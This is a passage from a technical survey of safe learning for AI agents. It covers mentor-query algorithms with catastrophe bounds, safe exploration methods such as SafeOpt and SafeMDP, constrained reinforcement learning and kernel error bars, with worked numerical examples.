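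The test in step 2 requires a nearby case in which the instructor took the action the learner now proposes, so having been somewhere similar is not enough. Suppose the learner proposes braking 40 metres from the junction. If the instructor drove on at 40.1 metres, the stored answer from there is not evidence that braking is safe.

If the agent queries under step 3, it takes the mentor's action and loses nothing compared with the mentor. If it acts on a proposal that happens to match what the mentor would do, it also loses nothing. The only remaining case is a wrong proposal that passes the test. The mentor must then have taken the proposed action in some situation within ε, so by local generalization the mistake costs at most Lε. If R is the expected number of wrong proposals over the run, then

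total expected damage ≤ L · ε · R

The total expected damage here is the sum of the differences in safety probability between the mentor's actions and the agent's. Plaut and colleagues show that the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run exceeds the agent's by at most this sum. For example, ten mistakes that each add 0.001 to the risk can lower the chance of survival by at most 0.01.

### How many mistakes and how many queries

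The policy class determines R. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, a learner that sees every answer makes at most d mistakes. This learner sees only the answers to its training queries, so it makes at most d wrong proposals in the rounds with those queries. Since these rounds are a random k/T share of all rounds, the expected number of wrong proposals in the whole run is at most d · T/k. If the agent trains in one round out of ten, for example, the bound is 10d.

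For a class of finite VC dimension with σ-smooth inputs, the learner works with a finite list of policies, chosen so that each policy in the class differs from some policy on the list in at most 1/T of all situations. The learner gives every listed policy a weight, lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor at a training query, and picks its proposals at random according to the weights. The expected number of wrong proposals is then at most on the order of (T/k) · (d log k + 1/σ). For VC dimension 2 and a million rounds, the proof allows a list of up to 1.7 × 10^15 policies. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because the list takes so much computation to construct.

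The agent asks for help in three kinds of rounds. It makes k training queries on average. It also queries when a situation fails the familiarity test and the learner's proposal was wrong, which happens at most R times on average. Finally, it queries when a situation fails the test even though the proposal was right. Any two situations of this last kind with the same mentor action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later situation familiar. In n dimensions, the maximum number of situations that can be this far apart grows like (D/ε)^n, where D is the largest distance between any two situations in the run.

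To balance these quantities, Plaut and his co-authors set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Up to constant factors, this gives

- total expected damage of at most L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)
- at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D^n) expected queries

The damage and the share of rounds with queries both tend to zero as T grows. If an adversary picks the situations and d is the Littlestone dimension, the 1/σ terms disappear.

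These settings allow slightly more damage than the 2024 version of the algorithm but need fewer queries. In that version, by Plaut and colleagues, damage shrank like T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T and queries grew like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), or slightly faster. For two dimensions and a million rounds, the powers of T alone are 0.06 for damage and 250,000 for queries in the older version, compared with 0.1 and 100,000 in the newer one.

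For example, suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each situation, an adversary chooses the situations, L is 1, and the policy class has Littlestone dimension 3.

| | T = 10^6 | T = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity limit ε, also the highest cost per mistake | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Expected training queries | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Expected wrong proposals, at most | 30 | 300 |
| Total expected damage, at most | 0.3 | 0.03 |

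The longer run has ten times as many mistakes, but each does a hundredth as much damage, so the total damage is a tenth as large. An upper limit of 0.3 is still far from reassuring for a system that could kill someone, and lowering it to 0.03 requires a lot of supervision. If each answer takes the mentor ten seconds, 10 billion training queries take more than 3,000 years. By the proof's estimate, the shorter run could also need up to 120,000 familiarity queries if there are two actions, which would bring the share of rounds with queries to 22 percent.

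An agent can learn some classes of the same dimension with far fewer queries to the mentor. With the eight braking thresholds, for example, an agent that queries only inside the disagreement region makes at most seven queries and no mistakes. The general algorithm is useful for classes like intervals, where that region may never shrink.

The agent has to know T from the start, because both ε and k depend on it. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove this requirement by restarting the agent with a longer planned run each time the old one ends. These tricks work when the total loss only has to grow more slowly than T, but they don't seem to work when the total damage has to approach zero as T grows. An agent that doesn't know T behaves the same way in the first thousand rounds of every run, and if the mentor is optimal, any expected damage from those rounds remains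 in the total however long the run lasts.

### Thresholds against an adversary

Smooth risk can also protect an agent from the halving attack on threshold rules. The attack moves closer and closer to the threshold, where local generalization makes both actions almost equally safe.

Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for situations described by a single number. The agent divides the line into buckets of width 1/g, where the designer chooses g. It asks for help once in each bucket and reuses the answer whenever it returns. After T/g rounds in a bucket, the agent splits it in half and asks for an answer in the half that has none.

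Suppose there are a million rounds, situations lie between 0 and 1, L = 1 and g = 10,000. The agent can only make mistakes in a bucket that contains the threshold. Before it splits such a bucket, it makes at most 100 mistakes there, each doing at most 0.0001 damage, for a total of 0.01. The next bucket around the threshold is half as wide, so mistakes there do at most 0.005 damage, then 0.0025 in the one after, and so on. The total damage stays below 0.02, and the agent makes at most 50,000 queries. It doesn't need to know L or how many times the mentor's policy switches, though each additional switch can add another 0.02 damage.

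The adversary can still force many mistakes, but their combined harm is small. The 2024 paper left open whether smooth risk gives this protection for every class of finite VC dimension.

### The cost of more dimensions

The number of dimensions n determines how quickly the guarantee improves. If the designer halves ε, each mistake is half as harmful, but the agent may need 2^n times as many queries to cover the space, which is four times as many in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten.

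With the settings above, the damage bound is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound requires multiplying T by 2^(2n+2). The share of rounds with training queries falls at the same rate. The table keeps L = 1 and Littlestone dimension 3, and uses a million rounds.

| Dimensions n | Damage bound | Share of rounds with training queries | Factor on T that halves both |
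|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 64 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 53% | 4.2 million |
| 100 | 2.8 | 93% | 6 × 10^60 |

A damage bound above 1 is useless, since no agent can lose more than its whole chance of survival. Even in two dimensions, the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 7 × 10^14 rounds. Neural network embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there the bound is practically useless for any feasible run.

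This is an upper bound, so an agent may do much better. The proof assumes that situations could turn up anywhere in the space, whereas real ones may cluster in a small part of it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected before the run could also improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking the mentor. They note that the same exponent appears in 2012 work by Ortner and Ryabko on agents in infinite state spaces, where all errors are recoverable.

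### What the mentor has to be like

The mentor's policy must stay the same throughout the run. Suppose a hospital changes its advice on a drug halfway through because of a newly discovered interaction. The agent may then keep copying the old answers, because the situations still look familiar and its memory still contains cases where the mentor prescribed the drug. The risks can change from round to round, but the proof holds only if the mentor's old answers remain nearly as safe as the current ones.

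Two equally competent mentors who work alternate shifts can cause the same problem. If they give different answers in the same situation, the distance between the two cases is zero, so local generalization requires both answers to be equally safe. Their combined answers may also fit no policy in the class, in which case the limit on wrong proposals no longer applies.

The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's exact policy, a condition called realizability. If every policy in the class instead disagrees with the mentor in at least 1 percent of rounds, the learner makes around 10,000 or more wrong proposals in a million rounds. Each can do up to 0.01 damage, so the bound on total damage rises from 0.3 to about 100, which is too large to be useful.

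A smaller ε can't fix this. If the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, ε has to shrink faster than 1/T for the damage to vanish. Covering even a one-dimensional space at that spacing can take more than T queries. The agent then has to ask constantly or accept a catastrophe, as it did with 10,000 independent sections. A policy class for a real human mentor would have to include every quirk and lapse in the mentor's decisions.

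The mentor also has to be safe, because the guarantee is only relative to the mentor. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, its probability of surviving a million rounds is only about 0.37. Subtracting a damage bound of 0.3 leaves the agent with a guaranteed survival probability of about 0.07.

This problem gets worse as T grows, because the mentor's own risk accumulates even though the bound on the agent's excess risk shrinks. For a run of 10^12 rounds, the bound falls to 0.03, but the same mentor has practically no chance of surviving. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving, the mentor would need a risk of about 10^(−14) per round, which hardly any human mentor could achieve.

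Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that the theorem's explicit rates still let one calculate how quickly an agent with a fallible mentor becomes unsafe.

The model also assumes that the mentor's answer arrives before the agent has to act. This is realistic for a doctor reviewing a treatment plan, but much less so for a backup driver with half a second to respond.

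### Environments with irreversible consequences

So far, the guarantee compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it doesn't account for an agent gradually steering itself into a situation where even the mentor would do poorly. Plaut and colleagues therefore extend the result to *Markov decision processes*, models in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1.

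Nobody resets the agent, and some states may be impossible to leave. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting point minus the agent's. Each is scored on the states its own actions lead to, so an agent that ends up in Hell is compared with a mentor in Heaven.

The extension requires local generalization for transition probabilities. Let P(s, y) be the probability distribution over next states after action y in state s. For all states s and s′,

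‖P(s, m(s)) − P(s, m(s′))‖_TV ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The left-hand side is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same set of outcomes. With L = 1, copying the mentor's action from a state 0.01 away changes the probability of a crash, or of any other set of next states, by at most 0.01.

The algorithm stays the same. Because the agent never observes μ, the algorithm's guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. For any set of next states, μ can be defined as the probability of landing in that set. The guarantee then limits how much less likely the agent is than the mentor to reach it. Applying this limit round by round shows that the distributions of the agent's and the mentor's states never differ by more than the damage bound.

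Since a round's reward is at most 1, this difference costs the agent at most the damage bound in each round. Wrong actions can cost up to 1 more each. In total,

regret ≤ R + T · (damage bound)

In the two-dimensional example with a million rounds, this comes to 30 + 1,000,000 × 0.3 in total, or about 0.3 per round. With 10^12 rounds, it is about 0.03 per round. The average tends to zero even though the total grows. An average loss of 0.03 could mean that the agent does slightly worse than the mentor all the time, or that it has a 3 percent chance of spending nearly the whole run in Hell.

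The catastrophe guarantee has to be strict because the damage bound is multiplied by T. If that bound stayed constant instead of vanishing, the regret would grow in proportion to T and the average regret would never improve. The proof also needs a realizable class because learners that work without one typically have error bounds that grow like √T, which is too fast for the final step once multiplied by T.

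In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent's memory is empty in the first round, so no situation can count as familiar. The agent therefore asks the mentor and takes the same action. If the mentor knows the way to Heaven, the agent goes there too. Plaut and colleagues say their result is, to their knowledge, the first to guarantee sublinear regret for such environments with infinitely many states.

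However, the condition on transitions is much stronger than the condition on risk. The catastrophe model requires only that braking and driving on be equally safe where the instructor switches between them, which may be true 40 metres from the junction. But the two actions leave the car at different speeds. If each action leads to one exact next state, the total variation distance between the results is 1 even if they differ by only a millimetre. The condition then holds only if any two states in which the mentor's actions have different effects are at least 1/L apart. Random noise in the car's movement helps only if it is large enough to make the two outcomes hard to tell apart.

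A condition that tolerated harmless differences would suit real vehicles better, but the proof can't easily use one because it has to cover every possible set of next states. The agent doesn't know which differences will matter later, and in an irreversible environment a difference that looks harmless now could determine which states the agent can still reach.

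## What can an agent learn safely from a known safe start?

An agent with no mentor to show it what to do in new situations can still learn safely if it already knows one safe option and if safety changes gradually from one option to the next. It tries the safe option, measures its safety margin, and infers that options close enough to it are safe too. It can then try those and repeat the process.

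### Expanding a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The agent chooses from a finite set of options, such as the settings of a medical device. Each option x has a value f(x), and x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The agent doesn't know f, but it gets a noisy reading of f(x) whenever it tries x. Its goal is to find the option with the highest value without ever trying an unsafe one.

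The designer gives the agent a Lipschitz constant L for f and a safe starting set. For each option, the agent keeps a lower confidence bound ℓ(x), a number that f(x) is very unlikely to fall below. (Sui and colleagues compute it from the readings and a bound on the RKHS norm of f.) The agent certifies a new option x′ as safe if some option x that it has already certified satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

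where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two options. The left-hand side is the lowest value that x′ could have if ℓ(x) is correct. The agent only tries certified options.

Suppose the options are points on a line, with L = 2 and h = 0. The agent starts at x = 0, and its readings there give a lower bound of 0.6 on f. Since f can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, every point up to 0.3 must be safe. The agent then tries x = 0.3. If the lower bound there is 0.8, the certified region extends 0.8/2 = 0.4 further, to 0.7.

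If f falls to 0 at x = 1, the agent can't overshoot that point. For example, f(0.7) is at most 0.6, so the next extension is at most 0.3 and ends at or before 1. But the agent may stop before reaching 1. If neighbouring options are 0.1 apart, it needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 at one option to certify the next, so it never certifies options beyond the point where the margin drops below 0.2.

In each round, SafeOpt picks the option with the most uncertain value among those that might be the best and those near the border that might enlarge the certified region. It includes the border options because it may have to try mediocre options before it can certify a good one. In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified option with the highest optimistic estimate. The simpler rule was also safe, but it sometimes got stuck because it didn't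 try poor options at the border.

Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option the agent tries is safe and the agent finds, after a finite number of trials, an option within ε of the best one it can safely reach. If falling below the threshold causes a catastrophe, this is the strictest kind of catastrophe guarantee. The number of trials in the theorem grows with the number of reachable options and with 1/ε².

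Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a poor pattern of electrical stimulation can cause pain and set back recovery. A standard algorithm without a safety rule soon chose patterns below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

All of this requires the agent to measure its safety margin while it is still safe. This is realistic for quantities like temperature, slope or distance to an obstacle. It is much harder if the agent only sees whether a catastrophe happened, because having had none so far is weak evidence that the risk is low.

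### Unsafe gaps and empty starting sets

SafeOpt never reaches a safe region beyond an unsafe gap. In the example, suppose f drops below 0 just after x = 1 and rises above 0 again at 1.1, and the best option is at 1.5. Because f(1) = 0 and L = 2, the value at any certified point x below 1 is at most 2(1 − x). That point can therefore certify only points within a distance of 1 − x, none of which lie beyond 1. This is true however accurate the readings are and however narrow the gap is.

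A cleverer algorithm that relied on the same assumption couldn't cross the gap either. In a second possible world, f is the same up to 1 but keeps falling beyond it. Every reading the agent can safely take is equally likely in both worlds, so it can't tell whether the option at 1.5 is excellent or disastrous. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their agent with the best option in the reachable set instead of the best option overall. A designer who knows that 1.5 is safe can add it to the starting set, and the agent can then explore on both sides of the gap.

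If the starting set is empty, the agent can never certify any option, because the rule certifies new options only from those already certified. Smoothness alone can't certify the first option, because L limits how much f changes but doesn't determine how high it is. If f satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so does f − 100, and an option that is safe under f may be unsafe under f − 100. The agent could distinguish the two functions only by taking a reading, which means trying an option that hasn't been certified.

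In engineering, a starting set can be easy to find. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a small drone. Their starting set was a group of controller settings they knew to be safe.

### When actions move the agent

SafeOpt can try certified options in any order, but a robot has to travel between places and may be unable to leave some of them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to such cases with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Its example is a rover exploring Mars. A crater may have a flat floor that is safe to drive on, but if the walls are too steep to climb, the rover can never leave.

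Before the agent may visit a new state, SafeMDP requires three things:

- the state satisfies the same certification rule as in SafeOpt;
- the agent can reach it in one step from a state it may already visit;
- from there, the agent can return to those states by a path that passes only through certified states.

The return path may have many steps, but the agent must identify it before it sets out. In the rover example, the agent may climb at most 25 degrees, or about 0.47 metres for each metre travelled. It may drive down a drop of 0.6 metres but can't climb back up, so it takes the drop only if it has already certified another way out.

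Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. The agent must know exactly where each action leads. It also needs safety measurements, which can be noisy, a Lipschitz constant, and a starting set in which it can travel safely from any state to any other. The starting set can be a single state if the agent can stay there. The agent doesn't need to be reset, because it can always return to the starting set safely.

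On a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, the agent explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable terrain. It soon got stuck when it was not required to keep a way back, and when the limit on slopes was removed, it drove over the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. Turchetta and colleagues ran these trials with less cautious settings than their theorem requires, so the 80 percent does not show how much an agent with the full guarantee would explore.

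SafeMDP requires a way back from every state it enters. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can leave neither state, so SafeMDP would never enter Heaven. The requirement is the right choice for a rover that should avoid getting trapped, but it rules out every irreversible step, including beneficial ones.

### Starting from a safe policy

Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a whole policy that the agent knows to be safe. In the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, this policy must be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost c₀ is below the limit τ. The difference τ − c₀ is called the slack. The agent follows the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. If the safe policy costs 0.02 per episode and the limit is 0.10, the agent begins to try other policies once its estimate is below 0.06. Less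 slack means a larger bound on lost reward. If c₀ were 0.06, the slack would be half as large, and the main term in the bound would double.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, allow an adversary to change the agent's objective from one episode to the next, while safety costs still come from a fixed distribution. In each episode, their agent randomizes between the known safe policy and a more ambitious one, with a probability low enough to keep the expected cost within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. Suppose the safe policy costs 0.02, the limit is 0.10 and the ambitious policy could cost as much as 1. If p is the probability of choosing the ambitious policy, the agent needs

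1 · p + 0.02 · (1 − p) ≤ 0.10

which allows p to be about 0.08.

Neither paper assumes that cost changes gradually between states. The agent can try something entirely unknown because it does so rarely enough for the slack to cover the possible cost. This works well for costs that can be averaged, such as wear on a machine. But if a cost of 1 represents a catastrophe, the agent in the example runs a possibly catastrophic policy in 8 percent of its early episodes and still satisfies the constraint. With a limit of one in a million and a safe policy with zero cost, it could try the unknown policy only about once in a million episodes. A limit of zero leaves no slack, because no policy can have a negative cost.

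Stradi and colleagues also consider an agent that doesn't know a strictly safe policy but can assume one exists. The agent first spends a limited number of episodes finding such a policy, then uses it as its safe start. The total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. Unlike the similar bound of Liu and colleagues, this one doesn't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The constant can still be large enough to allow a catastrophe. Stradi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that without some such prior knowledge, no algorithm can be safe in every episode and also achieve sublinear regret, even with a simple row of slot machines.

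Both methods need observed safety costs and resets, which rule out damage that carries over to later episodes.

### Learning by abstaining

Liaw and Plaut's agent cannot choose where to experiment. In each round, it can only commit to its ready-made policy or abstain for a reward of 0. The situation x is a list of n numbers, drawn in each round from the same unknown distribution, independently of the other rounds. The origin, where all the numbers are zero, represents the most familiar situation, and the distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar x is.

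Let r(x) be the reward from committing in situation x, which has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit. The agent observes it, with some noise, only when it commits. Liaw and Plaut assume that r is Lipschitz with constant L and that r(0) is positive, so committing is beneficial in the most familiar situation. Together, these assumptions limit the harm that committing can do:

r(x) ≥ r(0) − L · ‖x‖ > −L · ‖x‖

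If L = 1, committing at a distance of 5 from the origin loses less than 5.

Situations far from the origin can therefore cause very large losses. Liaw and Plaut prove that an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance from the origin is infinite, as it is for some distributions in which extreme values are common. Many standard algorithms begin this way because they try every action at least once.

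Their own algorithm divides the space into boxes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. It trusts every box that touches a ball of radius ln T around the origin. In each round, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. If x is not in a trusted box, it abstains.
2. If x is in a trusted box, it takes the average reward it has observed there, then adds a margin for statistical error and the most that r can vary within the box. If the total is below zero, committing there is almost certainly harmful, and it abstains.
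3. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

For a million rounds in one dimension, each box is 0.01 wide and the trusted region extends about 13.8 in each direction. If L = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent commits about 115 times in a box where the average reward is −1 before it stops, but only about twice in a box where the average is −10.

SafeOpt avoids an option until evidence shows it is safe, whereas Liaw and Plaut's agent commits inside the trusted region until evidence shows that committing is harmful. With L = 2 and a known reward of 0.6 at the origin, SafeOpt's rule would at first let the agent commit only within a distance of 0.3 from the origin. Liaw and Plaut's agent may commit at a distance of 13.8, where it could lose 27.

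Regret here is the difference between the total reward of the best choices and the agent's total reward. Liaw and Plaut show that its expected value is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers harmful commitments inside the trusted region. The second covers situations outside it, where abstaining forgoes a reward of at most 1 per round.

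The second term depends on how often far-out situations occur. If x follows a normal distribution with variance 5, practically none of a million situations lie beyond 13.8. If x follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, about 46,000 do. The trusted region keeps expanding as T grows, so for any fixed distribution the share of situations outside it tends to zero and the regret is sublinear.

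However, the bound takes a long time to become useful. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T. With L and σ both equal to 1, and ignoring constant factors, the first term falls below T only after about half a billion rounds in one dimension and about 10^394 rounds in ten dimensions.

The algorithm did much better than this in simulations of up to 500,000 rounds in one dimension. With Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|, a standard exploring algorithm suffered enormous losses, while the cautious agent learned to commit near the origin and abstain elsewhere. With normally distributed inputs, the standard algorithm also did well, because extreme inputs were too rare to matter.

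This result limits the size of each loss but isn't a catastrophe guarantee. Even an unlucky commitment loses at most slightly more than L · ln T, which is tiny compared with a total of up to T, so the agent avoids any single loss large enough to ruin the run. But suppose losing 10 means someone dies. With L = 1, the trusted region includes situations where this could happen once T exceeds about 22,000, and the theorem doesn't keep the number of such losses at zero or below a fixed limit. Longer planned runs make this agent bolder, whereas they make the mentor-based agent of Plaut and colleagues more cautious. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given error in their model stops being catastrophic once T is large enough.

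A designer could instead fix the radius of the trusted region at about 10/L, so that no commitment could cause a loss much greater than 10. The agent would then abstain in the same share of situations no matter how long the run lasted, and its regret could grow in proportion to T. It could still suffer many losses below the limit.

### A safe start compared with a mentor

The table lists what each method requires.

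| Work | Known at the start | What the agent observes | Resets | Must know L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues | at least one safe option | noisy safety values | not needed, since trials don't affect each other | yes |
| Turchetta and colleagues | connected safe states and the effect of every action | noisy safety values | no | yes |
| Liu and colleagues, Stradi and colleagues (known safe policy) | a strictly safe policy and its cost | safety costs | every episode | no |
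| Liaw and Plaut | a harmless fallback, and a policy that works in familiar situations | noisy rewards after committing | not needed, since situations are independent | yes |
| Plaut and colleagues | a class that contains the mentor's policy | the mentor's answers | no | no |

An agent that starts from a known safe state has to use its own measurements to learn what else is safe. A mentor can instead tell the agent what to do in any situation where it asks, including situations on the far side of an unsafe gap. The agent then needs no safety readings, because the mentor's answers already take safety into account, but it depends on the mentor answering in time. Turchetta and colleagues note that a Mars rover can travel 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth, and an agent that explores from a safe start doesn't have to wait for them.

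The two approaches also differ in what the agent can achieve. An agent with a mentor is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as the mentor. SafeOpt's agent can discover options better than any that its designers knew, as long as it can reach them through safe options.

A safe start is less useful when the agent can't choose its situations. SafeOpt's agent can keep choosing options certified as safe forever, but a car may suddenly meet a situation unlike any it has seen. Without a mentor, it then needs a fallback that is harmless in every situation. Stradi and colleagues argue that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for an automated trading system, which can stop placing orders, but a car at motorway speed can't safely do nothing.

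Designers can also combine SafeOpt with a mentor. If the mentor identifies one safe option beyond an unsafe gap, SafeOpt can add it to the starting set and explore the region around it, which the agent could never have certified as safe from its own trials.

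## What does a bound on a function's norm add?

Besides the Lipschitz constant L, SafeOpt needs an upper limit B on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how large and how uneven the function is, relative to a chosen measure of similarity. SafeOpt uses B to turn noisy readings into lower bounds. With this limit, a few readings give error bars for every option, including those the agent has never tried.

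### Kernels and the norm

A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a function that expresses the similarity of two inputs as a number. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. (It is unrelated to the lower bound ℓ(x) in SafeOpt's rule.) With ℓ = 0.5, the similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.88 at a distance of 0.25, 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 1.

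If one input stays fixed at z, then k(x, z) is a bump-shaped function of x with its peak at z. The *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of a kernel contains every function that one can build by adding such bumps with positive or negative weights, f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, zᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The norm of f, written ‖f‖, is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and one of height 3 has norm 3. The norm also grows when a function becomes less smooth, as Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. With ℓ = 0.5, a function that equals 1 at both 0 and 0.25 can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one that drops from 1 at 0 to −1 at 0.25 needs a norm of at least 4.1. A single bump is too wide to drop that sharply, so the function has to combine a bump of height 8.5 with one of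 height −8.5 that nearly cancels it.

### How far a function can change

The formula for the norm comes from an *inner product*, an operation that combines two functions into one number, much as the dot product does for two lists of numbers. If f has weights aᵢ at points zᵢ and g has weights bⱼ at points wⱼ, then

⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ k(zᵢ, wⱼ)

If g is a single bump at x, the right-hand side becomes Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, x), which is f(x). The value of f at any point x is therefore its inner product with the bump at x. This is the *reproducing property*, and it gives

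f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. If the norm of f is at most B, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · d_k(x, x′)

where d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)) is the *kernel distance*, the norm of the difference between the two bumps. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this inequality as folklore and gives the same short proof.

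For the Gaussian kernel and two points a distance r apart, the kernel distance is √(2 − 2exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))). Since 1 − e^(−u) ≤ u, this is at most r/ℓ. A function with norm at most B therefore has a Lipschitz constant L of at most B/ℓ. With B = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, L is at most 4. A designer who knows B doesn't need to find L separately, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) notes that some popular versions of SafeOpt don't use L to determine which options are safe.

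Not every kernel gives a Lipschitz constant. The Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), has a sharp peak at x = x′. With ℓ = 0.5, two points 0.01 apart have a kernel distance of 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the Gaussian kernel. For nearby points, the Laplace kernel distance shrinks only like √|x − x′|, so a bound on the function's norm does not bound its slope.

Unlike L, the bound B on the norm limits a function's height. Since k(x, x) = 1 for both kernels, f(x) always lies between −B and B. This rules out shifting a function down by 100, which the Lipschitz condition allows. The agent still needs a safe starting set, because if f has norm at most B, so does −f, and without any readings the agent can't tell which of the two it faces.

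### From one reading to an error bar

Suppose first that the readings contain no noise. The agent's prediction m is the function with the smallest norm that passes through all of them. At any point x, m(x) is a weighted sum of the readings, so the error f(x) − m(x) is the inner product of f with the bump at x minus a weighted sum of the bumps at the observed points. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

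|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B · s(x)

where s(x) is the norm of that difference between bumps. It measures how poorly the observed points represent x. It is 0 at an observed point and approaches 1 far away from all of them.

For example, take ℓ = 0.5, a safety threshold of 0 and a single reading, f(0) = 1. At x = 0.25, the similarity to the observed point is 0.88, so

- m(x) = 0.88 · 1 = 0.88
- s(x) = √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.47
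- lower bound = 0.88 − 0.47 · B

With the same reading, whether the agent can certify x = 0.25 as safe depends on B. The lower bound is 0.18 if B = 1.5, so the agent can certify the point, but it falls to −0.06 if B = 2, and the agent can't.

However, this error bar is wider than necessary because it uses the full B, even though any function with f(0) = 1 already has a norm of at least 1. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2020) proves a tighter version that replaces B with √(B² − ‖m‖²). The lower bounds then become 0.36 for B = 1.5 and 0.07 for B = 2, so the agent can certify the point in both cases.

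The proof also shows when a point cannot be certified. If f(0) = 1 and f(0.25) = v, the squared norm of f is at least 1 + (v − 0.88)²/0.47², so for v = 0 the norm is at least 2.13. If the bound B is larger than this, some function satisfies the assumptions and matches the reading f(0) = 1 but is unsafe at 0.25, so no method could certify that point.

### Error bars from noisy readings

With noise, the prediction no longer passes through every reading but balances a close fit against a small norm. (The formulas for m and s are those of Gaussian process regression, which treats f as random, whereas here f is fixed and unknown.) Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

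|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ β · s(x), with β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The terms of β are as follows:

- B covers the error that would remain if the noise happened to be zero in every reading.
- R measures the size of the noise. Noise that always stays between −R and R qualifies, and so does normally distributed noise with standard deviation R.
- γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that this number of readings could reveal about f if the agent took them at the most informative points. For the Gaussian kernel in d dimensions, it grows at most like (ln T)^(d+1) over T rounds.
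- δ is the chance that the error bars fail.

The error bars hold for every x and every round at once. Safety requires this because the agent uses the error bars to choose its next option, and one wrong bar could lead it to certify an unsafe option. Chowdhury and Gopalan note that a similar earlier result covered only a single fixed x.

Making δ very small widens the error bars only slightly. With B = 2, R = 1 and γ = 10, β is 7.6 for a failure chance of 1 percent and 9.0 for one in a million, so the error bars become about a fifth wider while failure becomes 10,000 times less likely.

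The original SafeOpt used an earlier formula, β = √(2B² + 300γ · ln³(t/δ)), where t is the round. With the same numbers and δ = 0.01, β is about 1,500 after 100 rounds. An agent that kept measuring one point would then need more than two million readings to bring the error there below 1. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) reports that bounds of this kind were too cautious to be useful, so practitioners often replaced them with rules of thumb that void the guarantee. The paper's version replaces γ with a quantity calculated from the points the agent measured.

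### Why infinite VC dimension does no harm

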